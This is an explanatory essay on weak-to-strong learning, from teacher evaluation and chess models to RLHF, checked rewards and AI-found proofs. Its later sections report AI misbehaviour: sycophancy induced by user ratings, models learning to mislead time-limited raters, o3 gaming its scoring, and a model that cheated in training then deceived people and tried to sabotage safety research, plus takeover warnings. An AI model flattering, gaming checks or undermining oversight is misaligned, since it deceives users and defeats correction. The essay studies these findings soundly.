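Teachers judged by their students' results can be tempted in the same way. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records from the US Air Force Academy to examine how well such results measure teaching quality. The sample was 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, according to Big Education Ape's *Two Professors Try to Redefine Professor Quality* (2010).

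The US Air Force Academy assigned students to professors at random in required introductory courses, so no professor could attract the best students. In a passage quoted in kitchen table math's *student evaluations & college calculus at the USAFA* (2010), Carrell and West explain that students with a terrible teacher in their first calculus course still had to take the second one and six engineering courses, even if they had decided to study the humanities. At most universities, students put off by a bad first course could avoid the subject, and nobody would know how they would have done in later courses.

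In mathematics, students whose professors got good results in the first course did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of professors with more experience, higher rank and higher degrees did worse at first but better later.

Students' ratings of their professors predicted how well the students did in the professor's own course, but poorly predicted how well they did afterwards. A university that promoted its most popular professors would therefore be choosing those who raised current results. The physicist Chad Orzel points out in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated* that the negative relationship between results in the first course and in later ones was small, so the Academy's best-rated professors were not doing students serious harm. But a university that uses first-course results to measure good teaching would expect a clearly positive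 relationship, and there wasn't one.

One likely reason is that all professors saw the exam in advance and had to decide how much time to spend on work that would raise exam scores but might have little lasting value. Another possible reason is that students who struggled under a demanding professor learned to study harder, while those who found the first course easy were unprepared for the second.

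Better measurement would not solve the problem, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a professor has 40 lessons. Each lesson spent practising likely exam questions adds 1 point to his students' exam score and 0.2 points to their score in the next course. Each lesson spent explaining the ideas adds 0.6 points to the exam score and 0.8 to the later one.

| How the professor spends 40 lessons | Points added to the exam score | Points added in the next course |
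|---|---|---|
| All on exam practice | 40 | 8 |
| Half on each | 32 | 20 |
| All on explanation | 24 | 32 |

If the university judges the professor by exam scores, he does best by spending every lesson on exam practice. But if those scores vary a lot from year to year for other reasons, he may never notice that exam practice raises them, and may keep explaining the subject instead. A more precise exam would help him notice sooner. Random errors in feedback slow learning whether the feedback rewards the right thing or the wrong one, so when it rewards the wrong one, they can protect the professor's students. A similar concern applies to AI models that learn to please human raters.

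A student whose feedback is wrong, late or easy to game may well surpass her teacher on the measure used. With enough practice on old calculus exams, she could outscore a professor who hasn't taken an exam in 20 years and still understand calculus less well than he does.

The Academy could instead judge professors by how their students do in later courses. This would reward the right thing, but the results would arrive a year or more later and depend partly on who taught those courses. Researchers with records of 10,000 students can average out much of that variation, but a new professor with two classes of 20 has too few students to do so, and would have to decide how to teach next term before the first results came in.

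## Language models trained by weaker teachers

The formulas that outdid the clinicians they copied used 11 scores from a single test. A language model can similarly outdo the chess players it copies, working from whole games. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers didn't give them the rules or a picture of the board, or reward them for good moves.

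The researchers then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish and calculated its rating from the results. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% against one rated 1000. These ratings are indirect, since the models never played the people they had learned from, but an error of 500 points is unlikely. The third model did no better than the strongest players it had learned from.

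### Always playing the most probable move

A model of this kind gives every possible move a probability. If it picks moves at random according to these probabilities, it plays a mixture of its teachers' moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a mixture can't do better on average than the best teacher, assuming all the teachers face the same positions. Developers can use a setting called temperature to change how the model picks moves. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

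Suppose that in some position the players chose the best move 40% of the time and each of two blunders 30% of the time. At T = 1, the model also plays the best move 40% of the time. At T = 0.5, it does so 0.4² / (0.4² + 2 × 0.3²), or 47%, of the time, and at T = 0.1, 90% of the time. At T = 0.001, the lowest temperature in the study, it almost always plays the best move. The models surpassed their players only at low temperatures. Simon did much the same with his parents' signs, but without any outside adjustment.

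A few positions accounted for much of the benefit. The lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average compared with T = 1, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for 20 moves and then give away a piece.

If the players all made the same blunder in some position, the model would make it too. The researchers think the third model failed because its training games lacked variety. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied less in those games than in the games used to train the other two models. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but more than random slips separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to be sure from only three sets of games, which differed in skill as well as variety. The researchers also stress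 that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Sources that know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can surpass a group of teachers, one of which is averaging out their errors. They tested all three by training the early language model GPT-2 on facts about fictional people and places. In the averaging experiment, each simulated source knew 20% of the facts and had a random wrong belief about each of the rest. A model trained on text from 100 such sources got over 80% of the facts right, because about 20 sources agreed on each correct answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

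Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions. A model can still learn the right answer if people write more about what they know. Suppose one lawyer writes ten times about a point of law, and five other people who share a misconception about it write once each. Two-thirds of the texts are right, although five of the six people are wrong. In the simulations, a model could be very accurate even when each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough sources and they mostly wrote about subjects they knew. The same process would make the model less accurate on subjects where the worst-informed people write the most.

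A model can also combine information from different sources. If one source identifies a book's author and another gives that author's birthplace, the model may be able to tell a reader where the book's author was born, although neither source could do so alone. Similarly, an apprentice who combines one master's blade with another's handle can make a better knife than either master.

### A small model teaches a large one

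The chess models had a great many teachers. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments of 2023 used one teacher at a time, and a student that had already learned a great deal from pretraining. The teacher was a small model, standing in for a person. Each experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of the questions for a task, then had it answer the other half.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.
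3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best score it could reach.

OpenAI measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the result is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. The result is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as the copy trained on correct answers. The measure does not show how large the gap was. With scores of 60%, 61% and 62%, the result would be 0.5, even though the student beat its teacher by only one point.

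All the models belonged to the same family as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The third task in the table was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Developers train reward models to do this and then use them to score a chatbot's output during reinforcement learning.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
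|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often more than 50% for the largest students | A confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | A chain of intermediate models |
| Predicting people's preferences | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, which added 10 to 20 percentage points |

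The student models almost always surpassed their teachers, but they did much worse on reward modelling than on the language tasks, and the researchers could not explain why. This result is the most worrying, because developers use reward models to turn human judgement into a training signal. OpenAI concluded that simply training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models.

A student can also surpass its teacher without benefiting from the teaching. In chess, some of the large models trained by much weaker teachers did worse than the same models with no training on puzzles.

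### Letting the student disagree

The confidence term rewards the student for keeping to its own view. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the student leans towards "no". Plain training pushes the student towards 70%. With a weight of 0.75 on the student's own answer, which counts as 0% for "yes", the target becomes

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 0% = 17.5%

This weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student follows the teacher more closely at the beginning. For the largest student and the weakest teacher, the term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped mainly by making the student copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

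The method depends on the student being right when it disagrees with its teacher. It made small students slightly worse, and it didn't help on every task. A large student with its own misconception would presumably become more certain of it.

### Teachers with the same accuracy and different errors

In these experiments, the student usually can't count how often the teacher gives each answer to the same question, as Simon could with signs, so it can only learn patterns across similar questions. In this setting, an error is consistent if something about the question predicts it, and scattered if nothing does.

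OpenAI used science questions to compare the effects of random errors with those of errors a student can learn to copy. The teachers were simple classifiers that used only some of the information available to their students, so a student could copy any teacher's errors exactly. These students were hardly more accurate than their teachers. The researchers then made a second set of labels with the same number of errors, placed at random. Students trained on those labels were substantially more accurate than the labels.

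In a third version, the researchers added random errors to one classifier's answers. The students trained on those answers were about as accurate as the original classifier, but no more so. They had removed the random errors and kept the consistent ones, as the formulas did with the clinicians.

Students quickly learn errors that are easy to predict. When the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real small model's errors. In the most extreme test, each question ended with the teacher's verdict, followed by "What do you think?", so the student could match its training labels by repeating the verdict. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence term it was only about 5%.

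These experiments are some of the clearest evidence in any field that the type of error matters as well as the number, because they held accuracy fixed while varying the errors in other ways. The errors were artificial, though, and human mistakes probably fall between random noise and errors that follow a verdict printed under the question.

### Why disagreement can be a good sign

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds on a result that Moses Charikar and colleagues published in 2024 about a student trained to match its teacher as closely as it can. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the remaining disagreement between them, where all three are averages of squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

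The reason is geometric. Imagine everything that the student could learn as a flat floor, with the truth as a point on it. The teacher is a point above the floor. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the floor, directly below the teacher. The truth, the student and the teacher then form a right-angled triangle, and by Pythagoras's theorem

teacher's error = student's error + disagreement

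because each of these is a squared distance. In the example, 0.30 = 0.20 + 0.10. The floor may have edges, in which case the student can do even better than this, which is why the result says "at most".

The student inherits the teacher's error, except for the part it cannot represent. If the student could copy the teacher exactly, its disagreement with the teacher would be zero and it would do no better.

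The result assumes that the student could learn the truth if it were trained on correct answers. If it couldn't, the student has an error of its own, which may be larger than the gain. The result also assumes that if the student could learn two things, it could learn any mixture of them. That holds for a simple model built on top of fixed features, but not in general for a language model whose features change during training.

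### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

The most accurate teacher may therefore not be the best one. Li and Cai give two cases in which the teachers have the same average error, 5. The student's error is 3 in the first case, where most of the teachers' error is of a kind the student cannot represent, and 6 in the second. They also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which the gains depended on both the teacher's accuracy and how well teacher and student complemented each other.

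Li and Cai prove that developers who don't know the correct answers can't always identify the best teacher by comparing the answers of different teachers and students. In one of their examples, two different truths are compatible with the same answers from every teacher and student. Under the first, the teacher's error is 3.25 and its student's is 4.25, so training makes things worse. Under the second, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so training helps. Developers could not tell which truth holds by collecting more unlabelled questions.

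A limited number of correct answers can be enough to choose between teachers. In one theoretical model, the number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how much they leave undetermined, but not on how complicated the student is. This is encouraging for human supervision, where people might be able to check a few answers very carefully. The proof covers only simple students whose learning is linear, so it doesn't apply to the full training of a language model.

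### What pretraining supplies

OpenAI explained its results as elicitation, meaning that the labels only draw out an ability the student already has from pretraining. If so, a student with too little pretraining shouldn't surpass its teacher.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how pretraining affects whether a student model surpasses a weaker teacher. The students were copies of two models saved at different stages of pretraining, 154 of Pythia and 317 of OLMo. Each copy learned from a smaller model's judgements of which chatbot answers were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to surpass their teacher. Later copies did better, until their scores levelled off.

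The researchers' mathematical model suggests why the scores stop rising. The student's remaining error includes a term proportional to the square of the teacher's bias, so doubling the bias quadruples that term. Taking smaller training steps reduces the effect of random errors in the labels, but not the effect of the bias.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show how elicitation could work in a small neural network. Pretraining narrows the student's search for a useful feature from a very large space to one with s dimensions. The teacher's labels then help the student find the feature there, in a number of steps that grows like s^1.5. For s = 100, this is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants, whether the original space had ten thousand dimensions or a million. The student also keeps its other skills, under assumptions about how the network stores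 them. The experiments used only artificial data.

An experiment with pictures makes it less likely that language models do well only because their pretraining text already contains the answers. OpenAI took models that had learned from pictures without any labels and trained them on labels produced only by AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. Its best student reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and that model.

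But AlexNet and the small language models had learned from correct labels, so these experiments show what happens when a weak teacher has learned the right task imperfectly. They leave open what would happen if correct answers had never been available at any stage.

### Too many lessons

A student can sometimes surpass its teacher without pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves this for a simple linear model in which the student is exactly the same kind of model as the teacher and its only advantage is the right amount of training.

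Suppose teacher and student each have 1,000 adjustable numbers. If the teacher labels 1,000 examples, the student has 1,000 equations for its 1,000 unknowns and can reproduce the teacher exactly, including its errors. With 300 examples, the student can only learn a simpler approximation. If the true pattern shows up strongly in the data and the teacher's errors are spread more thinly, that approximation can keep more of the pattern than of the errors. With too few examples, the student loses the pattern as well. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which language models also lost their advantage when they received too many labels from the teacher.

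Stopping training early can have the same effect. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simplified networks in which the student learns each component of the teacher's answers at its own speed. After time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with speed ψ. Suppose it learns the truth at speed 1 and the teacher's errors at speed 0.01. At t = 5, it has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the errors. By t = 500, it has learned all of the truth and 99% of the errors.

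If training stops at the right time, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's, on a scale where a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1. For example, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.01. The student reproduces the teacher if training continues indefinitely. The result rests on an approximation that the researchers checked with simulations but did not prove. The gain may be smaller when the truth has several components that the student learns at different speeds, because no single stopping time suits them all.

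In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training. When OpenAI's students were much larger than their teachers, they often improved at first and then got worse during the first pass through the training examples. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about ten percentage points more of the gap than stopping when the student agreed most with the teacher on new questions, but finding that moment required correct answers.

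### Keeping only the answers worth trusting

Developers can also discard the teacher's worst answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer was right, based on the teacher's internal activity as it finished answering. They then trained students only on the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right. The table gives results for a student with 14 billion parameters and a teacher from the same model family with 0.6 billion. The world knowledge score is an average over five sets of multiple-choice questions.

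| Percentage correct | World knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6 | 6.9 |
| Student before training | 79.4 | 0.0 |
| Student trained on a random selection of the teacher's answers | 86.0 | 38.1 |
| Student trained on trusted answers | 87.1 | 44.1 |
| Student trained on the same number of correct answers | 87.0 | 39.9 |

On world knowledge, the student scored 79.4 before training, while its teacher scored 52.6. By OpenAI's measure, the student had already recovered 78% of the gap between the teacher's score and the 87.0 that the student reached when trained on correct answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the student's own starting score. On that basis, training on a random selection of the teacher's answers gave the student 87% of the benefit of training on correct answers, and training on the trusted selection gave it all of the benefit.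 Other studies would be easier to interpret if they also reported the student's starting score.

For chess, trusted answers worked better than the official ones, mostly because of which puzzles the student practised on. Where the trusted move differed from the official one, it often led to a stronger position according to Stockfish. But these cases made up less than 5% of the training examples, and the student still scored 43.6% when the official moves were substituted. The trusted puzzles tended to be easier, but difficulty alone can't explain the gain, because a random selection of equally easy puzzles didn't help this student.

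The method did less well in another family of models, where the largest student scored 41.5% on chess puzzles when trained on trusted answers and 54.5% when trained on correct ones. Keeping only the answers on which two teachers agreed, which can include mistakes they share, worked less well than the trust network. The student in the table scored 85.1% on world knowledge when trained on those answers, slightly less than when trained on a random selection.

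The trust network has to learn from questions with known answers. These can come from a different set than the questions it is later used on, but the network became less reliable when the type of task changed. It therefore suits subjects where people can check answers to easy questions and need help with harder ones of the same kind, but it offers little where they can't check any answers.

Filtering also made it useful to train models in a chain. The researchers used the 0.6-billion-parameter model to train a slightly larger one, used that to train the next, and continued up to 14 billion parameters. The last model solved 48.2% of the chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model and 40.0% when it learned from correct answers. A chain without filtering reached only 39.1%. OpenAI had also tried unfiltered chains, which helped with chess but brought only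 small improvements on language tasks and none in predicting preferences.

### How human teachers would differ

OpenAI listed two main ways in which its experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human writing, so they could more easily copy the typical errors of their human teachers. The large models in the experiments had not been trained specifically to predict the mistakes of the small models.

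Second, the large models' pretraining data may have included something close to the tasks. The chess games in that data, for example, all came from players rated 1800 or higher, so a student model with a weak chess teacher had already been trained on much better play. Nobody has written down examples of superhuman work for a future model to learn from, so its superhuman abilities may be harder to elicit.

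OpenAI added that people may make different kinds of errors from small models, and that future models may learn differently from present ones. Both possibilities seriously limit what we can learn from the experiments. The researchers suggested studying some of these limits with human supervisors, such as schoolchildren who label questions for a strong model.

People can often label easy cases correctly but can barely label hard ones, so OpenAI also tried training models only on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test overall, but on the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. Better labels for easy work may not be enough to improve a model on work that people can't judge.

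### Whether a strong enough student copies its teacher

In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2025) argues that the effect should disappear if the student is strong enough. He compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. The reader expects grammatical sentences and can't predict the errors, so he learns roughly what he would have learned from a clean copy. A much more capable reader with enough pages might learn to predict the errors too. A model trained to predict the book would reproduce any errors it had learned to predict.

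Demski thinks this would take a student much stronger than the teacher. A modern computer must be far more powerful than an old games console to imitate it exactly. But human pupils often learn to guess what the teacher wants to hear, and they don't seem to need to be much cleverer than the teacher.

The theory mostly supports him. In Charikar's result, the student gains by disagreeing with its teacher, and a student that can represent all its teacher's errors may gain nothing. The students in the simplified networks reproduce their teacher unless training is stopped early, and the linear student does the same once it has enough labels. In the experiment that printed the teacher's verdict under each question, copying was easy and the language model gained little.

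Evidence from ordinary teachers is more mixed. On all three of OpenAI's tasks, larger students agreed with their teachers less often than smaller ones did, and on language tasks they copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose with student size over a very wide range, which is the opposite of what Demski expects in the long run. But on chess puzzles, the share fell as students grew.

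I think Demski is right about the limit, but these results don't show how close current models are to it. That probably depends less on the student's size than on how predictable the teacher's errors are to the student. The errors of small models are surprisingly hard for a large model to imitate. Human teachers' errors may be much easier to imitate, because language models are trained on so much human writing, including people's misconceptions.

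Demski also argues that elicitation is limited. If weak labels work by pointing the student to something it has already seen, its best results should be about as good as the best examples in pretraining, which in many subjects are the best human work. He allows that a model might go further by generalizing in ways that people don't, but the usual explanation for why weak labels work wouldn't fully account for that.

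He proposes to fix this by limiting the teacher's total influence. Each additional label would count for less than the one before, so even an unlimited supply could not force the student to copy the teacher completely. He says the details are unfinished. Someone would also have to decide how much influence a particular teacher should have, and a person supervising a more capable model may not have enough correct answers to work that out.

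## Models trained on human approval and models trained on checked answers

The students in weak-to-strong experiments learn from another model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so nobody has to supply a good one in advance. But training still requires a way to decide which answers to reward. People have to judge a reply about how to comfort a grieving friend, whereas if a user asks for a program that sorts a list, another program can run it and check whether the list comes out in order.

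### How ratings become rewards

Training on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Raters do this for thousands of requests.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices.
3. The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

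Developers use a reward model because training takes far more judgements than people could make. It gives each answer a score r, and predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the prediction is 73%.

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared, so developers usually penalise the first model for moving far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty, a fully trained model follows the rule

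new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the model starts by writing A and B equally often, and raters prefer A 70% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model writes A 70% of the time, which is frequency matching. With β = 0.1, it writes A more than 99.9% of the time, which is regularization, as in Simon's signing. If A is better, the model chooses more reliably than its raters.

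### Answers that a program can check

In the other kind of training, a program gives the reward. It may do this by comparing a final answer with the correct one or by running computer code, two examples given in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026). In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours those that score above their average. If two of eight attempts are right and each earns one point, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight fail, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

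Checking answers still requires input from people. Somebody must know the right final answer to compare a model's answer with it. Somebody must also write the tests for code, and incorrect code can pass if the tests are inadequate. A proof checker such as Lean needs only a precise statement of the theorem and accepted rules of logic. It accepts a proof if every step follows from earlier ones, so it can verify a correct proof of something that nobody has proved before.

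### A theorem that no teacher could supply

The two AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 are a good example. They concern the determinant and the permanent, two formulas for square grids of numbers. If a grid has a and b in its top row and c and d below them, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both formulas use one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest.

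A 20 × 20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products. A standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but it doesn't work for the permanent. The fastest known methods for the permanent of an n × n grid take about 2ⁿ steps, or roughly 10³⁰ for a 100 × 100 grid.

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no arrangement of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only like a fixed power of n, such as n³. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that VP is the class of formulas that can be computed within such a limit, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), in more than 40 years nobody had proved that the permanent needs more than about n² log n steps.

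Anthropic's proof shows that it needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, where c is some positive constant. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). To see why this settles the conjecture, write nᵏ as 2^(k log n). Anthropic's bound is larger whenever

c(log n)^(4/3) > k log n, or log n > (k/c)³

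For any power k, this is true once the grid is big enough.

*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that a research version of Anthropic's model Claude found a proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The paper has 70 pages and the Lean version has 73,000 lines. OpenAI's proof differs from Anthropic's at some key points, and its Lean version has 440,000 lines.

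Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Somebody has to read it and confirm, for example, that it defines the permanent correctly. But this is much less work than following the proof, and people who could never have found the proof can do it.

Models also went beyond human mathematicians in other results from the same months. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounts that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. OpenAI also proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the exponent was 2. The model had probably been trained on many papers by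 people who expected this, and it still proved them wrong. A reward model trained on those experts' opinions might well have scored an argument for 2 more highly.

Training a model with a checker improves only the qualities that the checker tests. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of a conjecture on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years. In a message that her husband Aaronson quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she complained that much of the proof was unclear and that it mentioned earlier work without explaining how it applied. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Lean does not check whether a proof is clearly written.

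### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training may raise that 5% to 80% without enabling the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

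In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The two results are compatible, since the first may apply to short training and the second to long training.

The distinction is also less clear for long pieces of work. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. Training has then made the model able to complete the proof in practice, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

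The proofs of 2026 count against the stronger claim that elicitation limits a model to the best work in its pretraining data, because that data contained no proof of VP ≠ VNP. Training on checked answers, better pretraining and a great deal of computing power for the search could each have contributed, but the proofs don't show which of them did.

Park and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model must already succeed occasionally before it can learn from checked answers alone. When they tried to teach logic puzzles to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, most of its answers were invalid, so most groups of attempts earned identical scores and it learned nothing from them.

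### A weak teacher who speeds up learning

A weaker model can speed up this kind of learning without limiting what a stronger model learns. Park and colleagues first train a small model with a checker and record how its next-word predictions change. They then train a larger model with the same checker. At each word, they split the reward's push on the larger model's predictions into a part along the small model's direction of change and a part at right angles to it. They multiply the first part by 1.5 and leave the second unchanged.

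For example, suppose the small model's direction is east, and the checker pushes the student 3 units east and 4 north. The method changes this to 4.5 east and 4 north. If the checker instead pushes 3 west and 4 north, the student moves 4.5 west and 4 north, away from its teacher. If the checker gives no push, the student doesn't move. The teacher's experience shows which differences are likely to matter, and the checker determines which way the student moves.

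The table gives average percentage scores for students with about twice as many parameters as their teachers. The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training.

| | Mathematics | Logic and other puzzles | Programming | Tasks with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Trained with the checker only | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
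| Trained to imitate the teacher only | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Trained with the checker, sped up by the teacher | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

Scores are averaged over training, so a student that learns quickly gets a higher score even if a slower one later catches up. But the students trained by imitation stopped improving near their teacher's level, while those trained by the new method kept improving. On one kind of logic puzzle, a teacher that solved only 29% helped its student reach about 88%.

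The teacher had learned from the checker, so the experiments don't show that a person's advice would work as well. They also don't cover tasks without a checker, where people's judgement has to guide the training.

### What approval can teach instead

*Cognitive Science*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists reasons why human raters may make systematic errors, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Training can magnify such errors just as it magnifies good judgement. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 55% of the time. In the earlier calculation with β = 0.1, a model that began by giving both equally often would end up giving the flattering answer 88% of the time.

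In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

Users seem to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those answers as better, so a model trained on these participants' ratings would have learned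 to flatter more.

Raters can also reward answers that merely look correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers within a time limit, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. After training, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems. They might have caught more errors with more time, but commercial raters also work under time limits.

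Raters seldom find out whether an answer was right, so they lack the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise. Years of rating may not make them much better at it.

### The child who has to hire an adult

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it and look after her. She can't read CVs or ask for references, so she has to rely on interviews and trial tasks that she invents. Cotra describes three types of candidate: saints, who want to help her; sycophants, who want to please her, whatever happens to the company; and schemers, who want the company for themselves. All three may give the answers she likes best.

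The child is relying on verdicts in cases where she can't tell good work from work that only looks good. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since developers can test a model thousands of times, examine its internal activity and change it by training. They can also disguise their tests, though this becomes harder as models get better at noticing them. But more interviews won't help the child much if she can't tell which answers are sound.

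Checkers don't remove this problem, because a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

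There is good evidence that models game their scoring. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did so in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, but in fewer than 1% at another set. Like the pupils who typed 1, 2, 3, 4 into the tutoring program, it sometimes took a shortcut when one was available.

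A model that learns to cheat in training may also misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in separate tests it sometimes deceived people about its aims and tried to sabotage safety research.

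The same study gives a reason for optimism. When the training instructions told the model that gaming the tests was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly did not appear. The researchers also chose tasks they knew were easy to cheat on. Developers can fix such tasks once they find them, and a proof checker is much harder to fool than a few programming tests.

This evidence supports Christiano's account of the mechanism much better than it supports his timeline. Experiments on cheating in tests show that a high score is weak evidence of good intentions. But a takeover would also require models that pursue control of their own accord, are able to gain it, and evade the people and programs monitoring them. The experiments can't show how likely all of that is within three years.

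### Judges with an assistant

If people's judgement limits what a model can learn from their approval, one remedy is to help them judge. Cotra proposed testing such help with a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task for which a model has more relevant knowledge than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model, and the researchers check those answers against the experts'.

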